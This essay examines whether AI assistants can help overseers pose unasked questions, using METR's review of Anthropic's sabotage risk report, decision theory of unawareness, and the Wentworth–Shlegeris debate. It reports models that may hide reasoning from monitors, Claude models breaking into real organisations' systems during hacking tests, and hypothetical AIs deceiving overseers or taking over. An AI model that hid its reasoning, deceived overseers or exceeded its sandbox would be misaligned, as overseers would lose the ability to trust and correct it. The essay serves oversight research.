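# Can AI assistants help human overseers pose questions they would not think to ask?

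## What an unasked question is and why oversight depends on it

In the oversight of AI systems, an unasked question is one that the overseer has not raised and whose answer could change the overseer's decision. The overseer is responsible for judging whether a system, plan or report is acceptable, and can approve, change or stop it. Overseers do much of this work through risk reviews, structured examinations of what could go wrong with a system before or during its use. A review covers only what somebody in it brings up. If nobody asks whether a valve can stick, the review contains no finding about the valve, and the final document looks as complete as if the valve were sound.

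Many of the AI systems now under review are language models, which are programs that predict text. Developers build a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. They then train it further, rewarding the outputs they want, so that it answers questions, writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer.

### The METR review of 2025

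*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses "sabotage risk", the risk that a model would, on its own initiative, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report deals mainly with Claude Opus 4 and puts the risk at very low but not negligible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote it as practice for when company policy would require such an argument for more capable models. An internal Anthropic team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the drafts.

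Part of the review concerned Opus 4's "chain of thought", the reasoning it can write out before it answers. People or monitoring software can read this text for signs of bad intent, but how reliable this evidence is depends on the training. If training lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or may keep cheating without mentioning it, and a reader of the reasoning cannot tell which has happened.

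According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the draft on August 20 and early on gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions on which it expected to base its assessment. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody knew of a reason for the model's reasoning to look misleadingly innocent. A narrower assumption listed under it was that training had not directly penalised reasoning about deception and similar misbehaviour. Anthropic answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. METR then asked for more detail in five areas: the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, any whistleblowing, and the extent of the pressure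 on the reasoning. Anthropic investigated the last of these further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

In the final report, Anthropic (2025) conceded that there had been "internal miscommunications" on the subject, which became clear only in response to METR's questions. Some pressure in training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic added that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for a later model, states that the training of earlier models could in principle have directly penalised some kinds of unwanted content in the reasoning, and that the training of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

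The overall conclusion did not change. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, but cited the training pressure as one reason to doubt the supporting claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Outsiders can check only part of this history, because Anthropic's checklist answers remain unpublished and METR was able to interview only one employee about them. As far as either organisation reports, people asked all the questions.

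Anthropic had the answer all along, and its internal reviewers also had access to evidence beyond the report, but the miscommunication came to light only when an outsider asked how much pressure there had been. METR has continued to ask questions, putting more than two dozen to Anthropic for its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

### Overseeing a system more capable than its overseer

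Ordinary supervision works because the supervisor can recognise a mistake. That is no longer a safe assumption when the system knows more than the supervisor. Researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

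They wanted to study the problem before such systems existed, and used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who only judge the result at the end. In a simplified first trial, with an answer key in place of the specialists, participants chatted with an unreliable model while they answered 100 multiple-choice questions. Some answered professional and school exam questions, and others had five minutes for each question about short stories of about 5,000 words. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. Only four people provided results for each task.

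The experimenters gave participants every question, so the trial measured help with answering. An overseer in a real review isn't given the questions. Most of the other methods the researchers discuss also start with a question someone has already posed. In debate, for instance, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer to a question while a human judges. There is also no answer key for checking whether a list of questions is complete. Specialists can tell a non-specialist what is missing from a list, but nobody has a complete list for a system that exceeds the specialists.

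### Three reasons a question goes unasked

An overseer may fail to ask a question because they forgot it, considered it unimportant, or never thought of it. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

Forgetting includes cases where everyone assumes that someone else has checked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to a misconfiguration in a test environment from an outside supplier. Anybody who runs such tests would recognise the question of whether the environment is really cut off from the internet. Yet according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress,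 the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A checklist helps because somebody writes the question down once and every later reviewer has to deal with it, however tired or rushed.

A checklist helps much less when the reviewer reads the item and decides it is not worth the time. The METR case is probably an example, though the documents do not settle this. Anthropic had no strict policy against the training pressure in question, and wrote in the Haiku system card that it did not consider faithful reasoning crucial for safety in the short term. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, likewise attributes the Opus 4 episode to unclear priorities. Such a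 reviewer needs an argument that connects the neglected question to something they already rely on. That argument was available, because all three of the tests Anthropic had used to measure the model's skill at sabotage involved monitoring its reasoning in some form. If the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning, those tests would have been weaker evidence.

The remaining reason is the hardest to document, because people seldom record what they did not think of. A likely example is Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which, the company later admitted, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Outside contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters meant to block help with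 biological weapons did not run on the platforms, to which roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no alert revealed the gap. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it corrected its February risk rating from very low to low. An employee may have thought of the platforms and let the matter drop. If nobody had, a checklist could not have helped, since it holds only what its writers have already thought of, and there was no neglected question to argue over. Somebody had to think of asking whether the contractors' tools ran the same filters as everything else. After that, checking is routine, and the question can go on the next checklist.

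METR's checklist includes a catch-all item in which the developer confirms that it knows of no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. Such an item can lead respondents to disclose facts they know but had not thought to mention, but not possibilities that have never occurred to them.

Whichever of the three reasons explains an unasked question, an observer sees only that the question is missing from the person's list. A study that finds such a gap therefore has not shown that the person could not have thought of the question. This matters when judging AI assistants, because one that recites standard concerns, as a checklist does, may do a great deal of good without producing any new ideas.

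### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a possibility that someone has thought of but not resolved. For example, METR said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models, so a reader can trust the conclusion a little less. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the overseer has not thought of at all. In formal theories of unawareness, this means the overseer does not assign it any probability.

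People can still suspect that unknown unknowns exist. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might have failed to test for some important category of bad behaviour, and called this "likely to be a live issue". After the discovery about the feedback platforms, the company thought it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Such a suspicion can justify a more cautious rating or a wider safety margin, but it gives the reviewer no particular place to look.

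Anthropic and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about how far a good list of known dangers protects against unlisted ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic examined eight ways a misaligned model might cause catastrophe and argued that this threat modelling was sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argued that preparing for eight named dangers teaches a developer little about a ninth, unless the eight work like a held-out test, one for which nobody prepared specially. Mowshowitz still found the list useful and even necessary, and agreed with Anthropic's decision to rate the risk low instead of very low to allow for its uncertainty. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because preparation makes the listed dangers unrepresentative of the unlisted ones. A review may handle every danger on its list well even if the list omits important ones.

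### The three-part test

Showing that an assistant helped with an unasked question requires evidence that the question was not on the human's own list, that it was relevant to the decision, and that the human took it up.

It matters that the overseer would not have asked the question, because an assistant that repeats what the overseer was about to ask saves only the time needed to type it. To establish this, the researcher needs overseers to write down their own questions before they see the assistant's, because people who have just read a good question easily believe they would have thought of it themselves.

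A question is decision-relevant when at least one possible answer would change which option is best, even if the actual answer does not. METR's question about training pressure qualifies, although the risk rating did not change, because a finding of heavy pressure would have removed one of the supports for Anthropic's argument. Without this condition, an assistant could succeed by asking many irrelevant questions that no human had asked, such as what colour the servers were, which presumably nobody reviewing Opus 4 asked.

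Taking up a question means looking for the answer or changing the plan because of it. A sound question on page 40 of a machine-written list has no effect if the overseer stops reading at page 10. But uptake alone is weak evidence that a question was worth asking, since people also pursue questions that lead nowhere.

The METR case does well on this test, with human reviewers in the role of the AI assistant. Anthropic clearly took up the question, since it investigated and revised its report. The least certain part is whether the question was absent before METR asked it. Anthropic has not published the questions it had asked itself, and the best evidence is its own statement that the miscommunication emerged only when METR asked.

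### Raising, answering and criticising

Raising a question and answering it are different tasks, and an assistant may be good at only one of them. Redwood Research describes later technical errors at Anthropic that again exposed models' reasoning to the reward signal, in about 8% of training episodes for the model Claude Mythos Preview. It suggests that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the fault, provided the reviewer knew it was something to avoid. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 random samples all miss the fault is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding that error, so an overseer could have asked the right question and still got the wrong answer.

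Criticism starts from something already written. When METR objected that a model might hide bad intentions without any elaborate reasoning, it was responding to a claim Anthropic had written. Criticism can lead to a new question, as it did when METR asked how much pressure the answer "negligible" meant. A critic can also object that a list of dangers is incomplete, but the objection is of little use until the critic names a missing danger. A reviewer could have tested every argument in the February 2026 report and found each one sound without ever considering the contractors' platforms.

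## Formal theories of what a question is worth and what it is to be unaware of one

A reviewer who never thinks of the contractors' platforms can't reason about them, well or badly. Several fields have studied parts of this problem, mostly without reference to one another. Philosophers of language have defined what a question is, and decision theorists can calculate what an answer is worth. Since the 1980s, economists and logicians have worked on the hardest part, which is modeling someone who is entirely unaware of a possibility. Together these theories explain how a reviewer can calculate without error and still assign no value to the most important question.

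### Questions as sets of answers

The philosopher Charles Hamblin argued in 1958 that a person knows what a question means when they know what would count as an answer to it. He later wrote that a question "sets up a choice-situation between a set of propositions". Van Rooy's *Utility of Mention-Some Questions* quotes this line as a starting point.

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, present a more exact version, which they developed in the early 1980s. A question sorts possible worlds, meaning all the ways things might be, into groups called cells. Every world falls into exactly one cell, and all the worlds in a cell share the same complete answer. This sorting is called a partition. "Does the system have flaw A?" has two cells. "Which of flaws A and B does it have?" has four: neither, only A, only B, and both. A partial answer rules out at least one cell. For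 example, "It has at least A" rules out two of the four. One question is finer than another if every complete answer to it also answers the other, so the question about both flaws is finer than the question about A.

The partition theory fits some questions badly. A tourist who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper needs one shop, not a full list, and an overseer who will stop a project over any serious flaw needs to hear of only one. Conditional questions, such as whether the alarm will sound if the filter fails, also fit badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a newer approach, inquisitive semantics, in which anything that resolves the issue counts as an answer, so answers may overlap. The simple partition is enough for yes-or-no questions about flaws.

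Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what the asker already believes. Robert van Rooij (who has also published as van Rooy) defines this using only the worlds that the asker considers possible. The question is relevant to the asker if those worlds fall into two or more cells, and irrelevant if they all fall into one. His example of an irrelevant question in *Comparing Questions and Answers* is asking for the official language of the Netherlands. A Dutch speaker already knows the answer. But the definition doesn't distinguish people who know the answer to a question from people who have never thought of one of its answers. It makes the question irrelevant to them too, because the worlds in which that answer is true are missing from the set they consider possible.

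### How one question leads to another

A question needs possibilities to distinguish between, so it might be derivable from what a person already accepts. Andrzej Wiśniewski developed inferential erotetic logic for this purpose. Wiśniewski (2012) describes it as a logic of inferences whose conclusions are questions.

In this logic, a set of statements "evokes" a question if their truth guarantees that the question has a true answer, but no single answer follows from them. For example, the statement that a leak came from either the filter or the log evokes the question of which it was. Because one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question is always true, any set of statements evokes every yes-or-no question that it leaves open. A reviewer's beliefs about a system therefore evoke the question of whether it has flaw B, but also the question of whether its servers are blue, provided that the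 reviewer's language has words for these things. Evocation can confirm that a question somebody has already put into words arises from the reviewer's beliefs, but it doesn't pick that question out from the endless others that also do.

Erotetic implication describes how one question leads to another, usually with the help of some statements. Wiśniewski (2005) names the transmission of soundness as one of the ideas behind it. If the original question has a true answer and the statements are true, the new question must also have a true answer. The new question must also be useful, meaning that each answer to it, together with the statements, narrows down the answers to the original.

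Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a system is safe to approve, and believes that it is safe exactly when it lacks flaw A. The question of whether it has flaw A then follows, and either answer would settle whether it is safe. But if the system could also have flaw B, the reviewer's belief is false, and valid reasoning from it leads the reviewer to stop asking questions at the wrong point. Once B is added to the belief, the question about A no longer follows under the strict definition, because finding no flaw A would leave safety undecided. The logic helps a reviewer reason from beliefs about the system, but it takes those beliefs as given.

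Jaakko Hintikka's interrogative model describes a whole inquiry as a game. The inquirer alternates between drawing conclusions and putting questions to a source of answers, such as a witness, an instrument or nature, and adds each answer to the premises. Before asking a question, the inquirer must establish its presupposition, which is what must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Who turned off the filter?" presupposes that somebody did. This rule explains why many questions come late in an investigation. Nobody at Anthropic could properly ask why the filters on the contractors' platforms were off before learning that they were. Yes-or-no questions presuppose very little, so the rules allow an inquirer to ask at any stage whether the filters are running, though nothing in them leads the inquirer to think of it.

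Sylvain Bromberger's essays in *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992) deal with ignorance that a person can express as a question. Bromberger says someone is in a "p-predicament" if they believe a question has a right answer but can think of no answer that survives their own objections. In a "b-predicament", the right answer is beyond anything the person can conceive. A reviewer who has never thought of flaw B does not have the question "Does it have flaw B?", so they are in neither predicament over it. But they may have the question "What else could go wrong?" and be in a b-predicament over that. The catch-all item on METR's checklist can leave respondents in the same position.

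### The value of an answer

Decision theory adds a reason for preferring one question to another. A decision problem has three parts: the actions a person is considering, the probability they give to each possible world, and a number for how good each action would be in each world, its utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(*a*) = sum over all worlds *w* of P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

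Without further information, the person should choose the action for which this is highest. If they can put a question first, they will choose the best action in the light of whatever answer comes back. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

Value of *Q* = [sum over all answers *q* of P(*q*) × the highest EU(*a*) given *q*] − the highest EU(*a*) now

Statisticians had a measure of what a question is worth by 1961, when Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer described the expected value of sample information. Van Rooy (2003) applied it to ordinary conversation in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, arguing that people ask questions because the answers help them decide what to do. The value is never negative, and it is zero when no answer would change the choice. A decision-relevant question therefore has a value above zero, provided that the asker gives some probability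 to the answer that would change the decision.

This is different from measuring how much uncertainty a question removes. In van Rooij's example, John is deciding whether to go to a party that Mary may attend. If both go, the evening is worth 12 to him when she welcomes his advances and 2 when she rejects them. It is worth 8 if both stay at home and 0 if only one of them goes. All four combinations of Mary's attendance and her feelings are equally likely. Going is worth 3.5 on average and staying 4, so he stays. Learning that Mary would welcome him raises the value of going to 6, and he changes his mind. The question of how she would respond is worth 1 to him on average, even though the answer doesn't reduce his uncertainty about whether she will come, which his choice seems to depend on.

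Because the formula gives every question a number, van Rooij can use it to rank any two questions for a given decision, but the ranking seldom holds for other decisions. A theorem that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell states that one question is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem only if it is at least as fine. If neither question is finer, which one is worth more depends on the decision. So there is no general list of best questions for reviewing AI systems or for anything else. The only general advice is to prefer finer questions when answers take no time, effort or money to get.

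### A reviewer who has thought of one flaw out of two

Suppose that approving a system is worth 10 if it has no flaws and −200 if it has any flaw, while rejecting it is worth 0. The reviewer has thought of flaw A and gives it a probability of 0.02. Approval then appears to be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8, so the reviewer is inclined to approve.

The system may also have flaw B, which the reviewer has never conceived of. B is independent of A and has a probability of 0.06. The chance that the system has neither flaw is 0.98 × 0.94, or about 0.921, so approval is really worth 0.921 × 10 − 0.079 × 200, or about −6.5. Suppose somebody asks about B first, and a check shows whether it is present. If it is, the reviewer rejects the system and gets 0. If it is absent, as it is 94% of the time, approval is worth 5.8. The average is about 5.5, which is 12 better than approving straight away,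 because the check prevents a loss of 200 in 6% of cases.

The reviewer's calculation gives this question no value, because the only possibilities in their model are "A" and "no A", and neither is divided into cases with and without B. For each course of action, the table compares the expected result that the unaware reviewer would calculate with the one that somebody aware of both flaws would calculate for themselves.

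| Course of action | With only flaw A in mind | With both flaws in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 5.8 | −6.5 |
| Reject now | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about A, then decide | 9.8 | 0 |
| Ask about B, then decide | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Ask about both, then decide | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The unaware reviewer and someone aware of both flaws would rank the questions in opposite orders. To the unaware reviewer, asking about A is worth 4 and asking about B is worth nothing. To someone aware of both flaws, asking about B is worth 5.5, and asking about A alone is worth nothing, because even a system known to lack A is too risky to approve while B is unresolved. An assistant that helped the reviewer find the most valuable question under the reviewer's own model would recommend asking about A. If the check found no flaw A, the reviewer would approve with more confidence than before, and the average result would be about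 −2.5, which is better than −6.5 but worse than rejecting the system without asking anything.

The question about A regains its value once the reviewer has dealt with B. Asking about both flaws yields 9.2, which is 3.8 more than asking about B alone. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which concerns software that asks people about their preferences, warns that a questioner who looks only one step ahead may fail to ask the right question, because part of a question's value lies in the questions that can follow it. Planning further ahead can solve this problem, but only for flaws the reviewer has already thought of.

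More information can even do harm. Suppose that A also has a probability of 0.06. The reviewer now calculates that approval is worth −2.6 and correctly rejects the system. If the reviewer checks for A first, 94% of the time they will find nothing and approve the system, expecting 10. Because of B, approval in those cases is really worth −2.6, so checking turns a safe result of 0 into an average loss of about 2.4. In standard decision theory, free information never lowers the expected result. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, proved that it can for people who are unaware of something, even if they have correct probabilities for everything they are aware of. The cause in Galanis's model is subtler than in this example, because what people learn also varies with what they are aware of, and they misinterpret what they learn.

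### Why standard models have no room for unawareness

Being unaware of flaw B is different from giving it a probability of zero, although the difference doesn't affect the calculation above. A reviewer who has considered B and ruled it out can say so, give reasons and respond to an objection. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a person planning a house who does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where they want it. This person doesn't know that the regulations forbid the driveway, but it would be absurd to say that they know they don't know this.

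Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each of which describes one way the world might be. An event, such as "the system has flaw B", is the set of states in which it is true. Dekel and colleagues considered adding to such a model the events a person is unaware of in each state, and imposed three conditions. First, somebody unaware of an event does not know that it is true, and does not know that they don't know it. Second, nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event, because knowing this would bring the event to mind. Third, somebody unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

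The proof is short. Suppose the reviewer is unaware of flaw B. The reviewer is then also unaware of the fact "I am unaware of B", and so does not know that they don't know it. But nobody can ever know such a fact about themselves, so the statement "the reviewer does not know that they are unaware of B" is true in every state. A standard model identifies a statement with the states in which it is true, so all statements that are true in every state are the same event. Since the reviewer does not know this one, they do not know any trivial truth, including "either the system has flaw A or it does not".

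Standard models normally assume that people know all trivial truths, and under that assumption the reviewer cannot be unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also tried a much weaker assumption, that anyone aware of an event knows the trivial truths about it, but the result is just as bad. Since the reviewer does not know that the system either has flaw A or lacks it, the reviewer must be unaware of A as well, and of everything else. A person in such a model is aware of everything, or else is aware of nothing and knows nothing.

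Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same set of states to describe both how the analyst thinks the world might be and how the person in the model thinks it might be. If the person is unaware of B, the states they imagine should leave B out, so that B is neither true nor false in any of them.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, question whether the result rules out standard models. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models can represent two of them and may fail only for the third. This dispute matters more to logicians than it does here. A model of an overseer with no concept of flaw B has to include B in the world but exclude it from what the overseer can consider, and the most direct way to do this is to use more than one set of states.

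Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) propose this solution in *Interactive Unawareness*. Their model contains many separate sets of states, called spaces, each with its own vocabulary, arranged from poorer to richer. In the two-flaw example, one space would describe both flaws, two would describe one flaw each, and one would describe neither. The real situation belongs to the richest space. The states that the reviewer considers possible belong to the space for A alone, where "the system has flaw B" is neither true nor false because that space cannot express it. The reviewer can still know trivial truths about A, so the collapse that Dekel and colleagues proved does not occur. Li (2008) built a related model to address the same problem.

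The model of Heifetz and colleagues also allows for several people with different vocabularies. An assistant that is aware of both flaws can work out that the reviewer is aware only of A, and predict that the reviewer will approve. The reviewer may suspect that the assistant knows of some further danger, but cannot have the thought that it knows of flaw B. The reviewer therefore cannot reliably get the missing question by asking for it, so the assistant has to raise it unprompted or in reply to a broader request.

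### Beliefs after a new possibility appears

Suppose the assistant does mention flaw B, and the reviewer sees at once that it is possible. Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning, does not cover this. It removes possibilities the evidence excludes and scales up the rest, but it cannot add a possibility or raise a probability from zero.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite direction. When a new possibility appears, some probability moves to it from the old possibilities, and the ratios between the old ones stay the same. In the example, the odds of A against no A were 2 to 98. If the reviewer now gives B a probability *p*, the cases without B together have probability 1 − *p*, and the odds of A among them remain 2 to 98. Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about choice, chiefly that discovering something new does not alter a person's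 preferences between options that differ only in the old possibilities. That assumption is reasonable when the discovery brings no other information. If the reviewer learned of B from a report that the test for A was also unreliable, the odds of A would have to change.

The rule does not determine *p*, but the decision depends on it. If B has probability *p*, approval is worth 5.8 − 205.8*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds about 2.8%. Two reviewers could both follow the rule, give B probabilities of 1% and 6%, and make opposite decisions. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where a person's initial probabilities come from either. The comparison is fair, but an overseer who has just heard of B still has no guidance on what probability to give it.

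The reviewer needs a much less precise estimate of *p* to decide whether to ask. If the check for B costs nothing, it is worth making for any *p* between 0 and 1. If it costs 1, it is worth making whenever *p* lies between 0.5% and about 83%. People who disagree widely about how likely a flaw is can therefore agree that somebody should look for it. Raising the possibility as a question may avoid the argument over probability that a warning invites.

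Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a probability and a utility to such discoveries. In the example, the reviewer could reserve some probability for "a flaw I have not thought of", and would reject the system if that probability were above 2.8%. Anthropic similarly allowed for unknown problems in its risk rating.

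*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) offers a way to measure what such a reserve achieves and misses. Quiggin separates the benefit of taking a possibility into account when choosing from the further benefit of finding out whether it is real. In the example, a reviewer who becomes aware of B but cannot check for it will reject the system and get 0 instead of −6.5, so the awareness is worth about 6.5. The answer is worth a further 5.5, because the reviewer can then approve the system in the 94% of cases where B is absent. A reserve for unknown flaws can secure the 6.5 but not the 5.5, since nobody can check for a flaw that has not been named.

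The proportions depend on how likely the flaw is. If B had a probability of 1%, awareness alone would not change the reviewer's decision to approve, because approval would still be worth about 3.7. The whole gain of 2 would come from the answer. Quiggin proved, for a broad class of decisions, that the two values have a fixed sum, so the more awareness contributes, the less information does. But only someone who has already thought of B can calculate either value, so a reviewer cannot use the formula to find out whether becoming aware of something would be worthwhile.

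### Enlarging the set of possibilities

These theories separate two jobs an assistant could do for an overseer. The first is to find the highest-value question about the possibilities the overseer already recognises, which a computer can do by applying a formula. The second is to add possibilities the overseer has left out. The theories describe what has changed after such an addition but give no method for making it. Success at the first job is weak evidence of ability at the second, which is a limitation of benchmarks built on a fixed set of possible questions.

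An addition need not involve a new concept. Karni and Vierø distinguish the discovery of new consequences, new actions and new links between the two. Columbus, setting out for India, could foresee shipwreck or turning back, but did not consider that there might be another continent. The French doctors who worked on the Panama Canal, by contrast, had every concept they needed. They stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew of the bowls and of the disease, but did not conceive that the two were connected. The gap in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report looks more like the doctors' mistake. The company knew of the contractors and of the danger from unfiltered models, but did not connect the two in its report.

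In Karni and Vierø's terms, a missing link is a possibility that the person could have described but treated as impossible, whereas a new consequence or action expands what they can describe. An assistant could find many missing links without any original ideas by systematically combining a system's components with the known kinds of harm. It could also suggest new actions. A reviewer who sees only approval and rejection as options has no reason to ask whether a trial with 50 users would expose flaw B, but that question becomes worth asking once an assistant suggests the trial.

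For the three-part test, researchers have to judge decision relevance using a model that includes the unrecognised possibility and that somebody better informed would accept. Under the overseer's original model, the question about B in the two-flaw example would fail, as would every question that depends on an unrecognised possibility. Uptake requires the overseer to understand the possibility, not just receive a verdict. If an assistant knew of B and said only "reject", a reviewer who obeyed would save 6.5 but forgo the other 5.5, and would remain just as likely to overlook B in the next system.

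The drawback of adding possibilities is that an assistant can generate them far faster than anyone can check them. Possibilities that are individually too unlikely to matter can still matter together, so dropping them to save time can be a mistake. Suppose B were replaced by ten independent flaws, each with a probability of 0.5%. Any one of them, considered alone, would leave approval worth about 4.8, and the reviewer could reasonably dismiss it. But the probability that at least one is present is nearly 5%, which makes approval worth about −4.3. A broader question is more useful here, such as whether a single test could detect all ten.

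## The argument that asking an AI what to ask is circular

An assistant might help an unaware overseer by suggesting possibilities the overseer hasn't listed. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether this can work when the system under review is more capable than the overseer. One of them, John Wentworth (johnswentworth online), argues that it can't, because an overseer who doesn't know what to ask also can't tell whether an AI's suggestions about what to ask are any good.

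### Harm without deceit

Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a hypothetical user who asks a future language model for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and the user publishes it, but the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. The user could have learned this by asking the model, but never thought of the question, and nothing in the request prompted the model to mention it.

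Taken literally, the scenario is dated, since today's assistants often volunteer warnings. Wentworth looked for a remedy in design. Some table saws stop when the blade touches skin, so their designers had to think of the danger once, and users don't have to think of it every time. A commenter on the scenario suggested a model that keeps talking with the user until the user clearly understands what the design would mean for society. Both remedies still require a person or the model to think of the bomb.

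In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), Wentworth extended the point to overseers who can read an AI's thoughts. The Hawaii chaff flower died out because people were building things nearby, and probably nobody gave the flower much thought. A mind reader searching the builders' thoughts for hostility to the flower would have found none. An AI could likewise make the environment unliveable as a side effect of some large project, without thinking about killing anyone. To raise the alarm, the overseer would have to work out on their own the consequences of a very complicated plan.

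Overseers could ask about each plan whether it will kill people. But there are countless other ways for a plan to do serious damage, and Wentworth does not expect people to think of them all in advance. The natural next move is to ask the AI which questions to ask, and his case against it runs as follows:

1. An overseer of a much more capable system will, by default, miss some of the questions that matter.
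2. An AI's suggestions help only if the overseer can tell the good ones from the bad.
3. Telling them apart takes the knowledge that the overseer lacked in the first place.

In another essay, Wentworth illustrates the last step with a medieval lord whose enemy knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees only someone running water through a heap of dung and mixing coal and brimstone into what collects underneath. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode. A second claims that the ceremony lets the enemy see the castle's defences from afar. The lord knows too little to judge between them, and a debate wouldn't help because he couldn't follow the arguments. He could have the powder made and tested, but that would mean mixing explosives at home on the instructions of an AI he has no grounds to trust.

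### Shlegeris's broad questions

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that overseers will be watching for any attempt to seize power. If they miss one, he argued, the most obvious explanation is that the AI worked to keep them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they will notice. He granted that a powerful enough AI could take over without such thoughts, much as people can build a house without considering the ants, but he thought this substantially less likely.

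He also doubted that overseers must foresee each danger. They can ask the AI whether it is unaligned, whether it will end up disempowering people, and whether they will be happy with the outcomes of the action it just proposed. They can ask every five minutes if necessary. Shlegeris thought that many misaligned AIs could answer correctly well before they were powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. If an AI instead admitted that it was dangerous, companies and governments would be far more willing to slow down.

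Wentworth replied that probably nobody would ask, because organisations of more than ten people are dysfunctional by default. Anthropic's oversight of its contractors' platforms gives this some support, although a fixed set of questions for every plan is one of the easier safety rules to follow. Wentworth also doubted that the answers would mean anything. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would produce whatever text tends to follow such a question on the internet. An inspector could correctly report that it was not trying to deceive anyone, and the overseers would then mistake its output for an answer. He expected models trained with later methods to have the same problem, since nobody knows how to train a model to answer from its own picture of the world. Shlegeris agreed about GPT-3, but he thought that a dangerous model whose answers people judged to be good would have to be thinking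 about deception.

Wentworth's most important reply was about the wording of the question about being happy with the outcomes. People can be happy with an outcome because they have not noticed what is wrong with it, so an AI could truthfully say they would be happy with the outcome of a plan whose damage nobody will detect. Overseers could fix that question now that somebody has pointed out the flaw, but Wentworth worries about flaws in other questions that nobody will point out.

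This argument seems too pessimistic about broad questions. An overseer can ask, "Is there anything about this plan that we would object to if we understood it as well as you do?" The question covers every danger the AI knows of, including those no person has imagined, and asking it takes no expertise. The difficulty moves from choosing the question to getting a truthful answer, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. When Ramana Kumar raised it in the discussion, Wentworth agreed that people would use a robust solution if anyone found one.

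Even a solution would not cover a problem that Leo Gao pointed out in the same discussion: an AI might also fail to realise that its plan will do harm. The AI would then answer the broad question with an honest but mistaken "no". The overseer needs a more specific question that prompts somebody to investigate a matter that neither the overseer nor the AI has settled.

### Recognising a good question

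The claim that overseers can't recognise a good suggestion is part of a wider dispute about how easy it is to check solutions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to Christiano's belief that checking is generally easy. If Christiano is right, people can safely delegate a great deal to AI. Christiano has argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort spent committing it. Wentworth answered that reviewers are not expected to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one problem meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under those conditions either.

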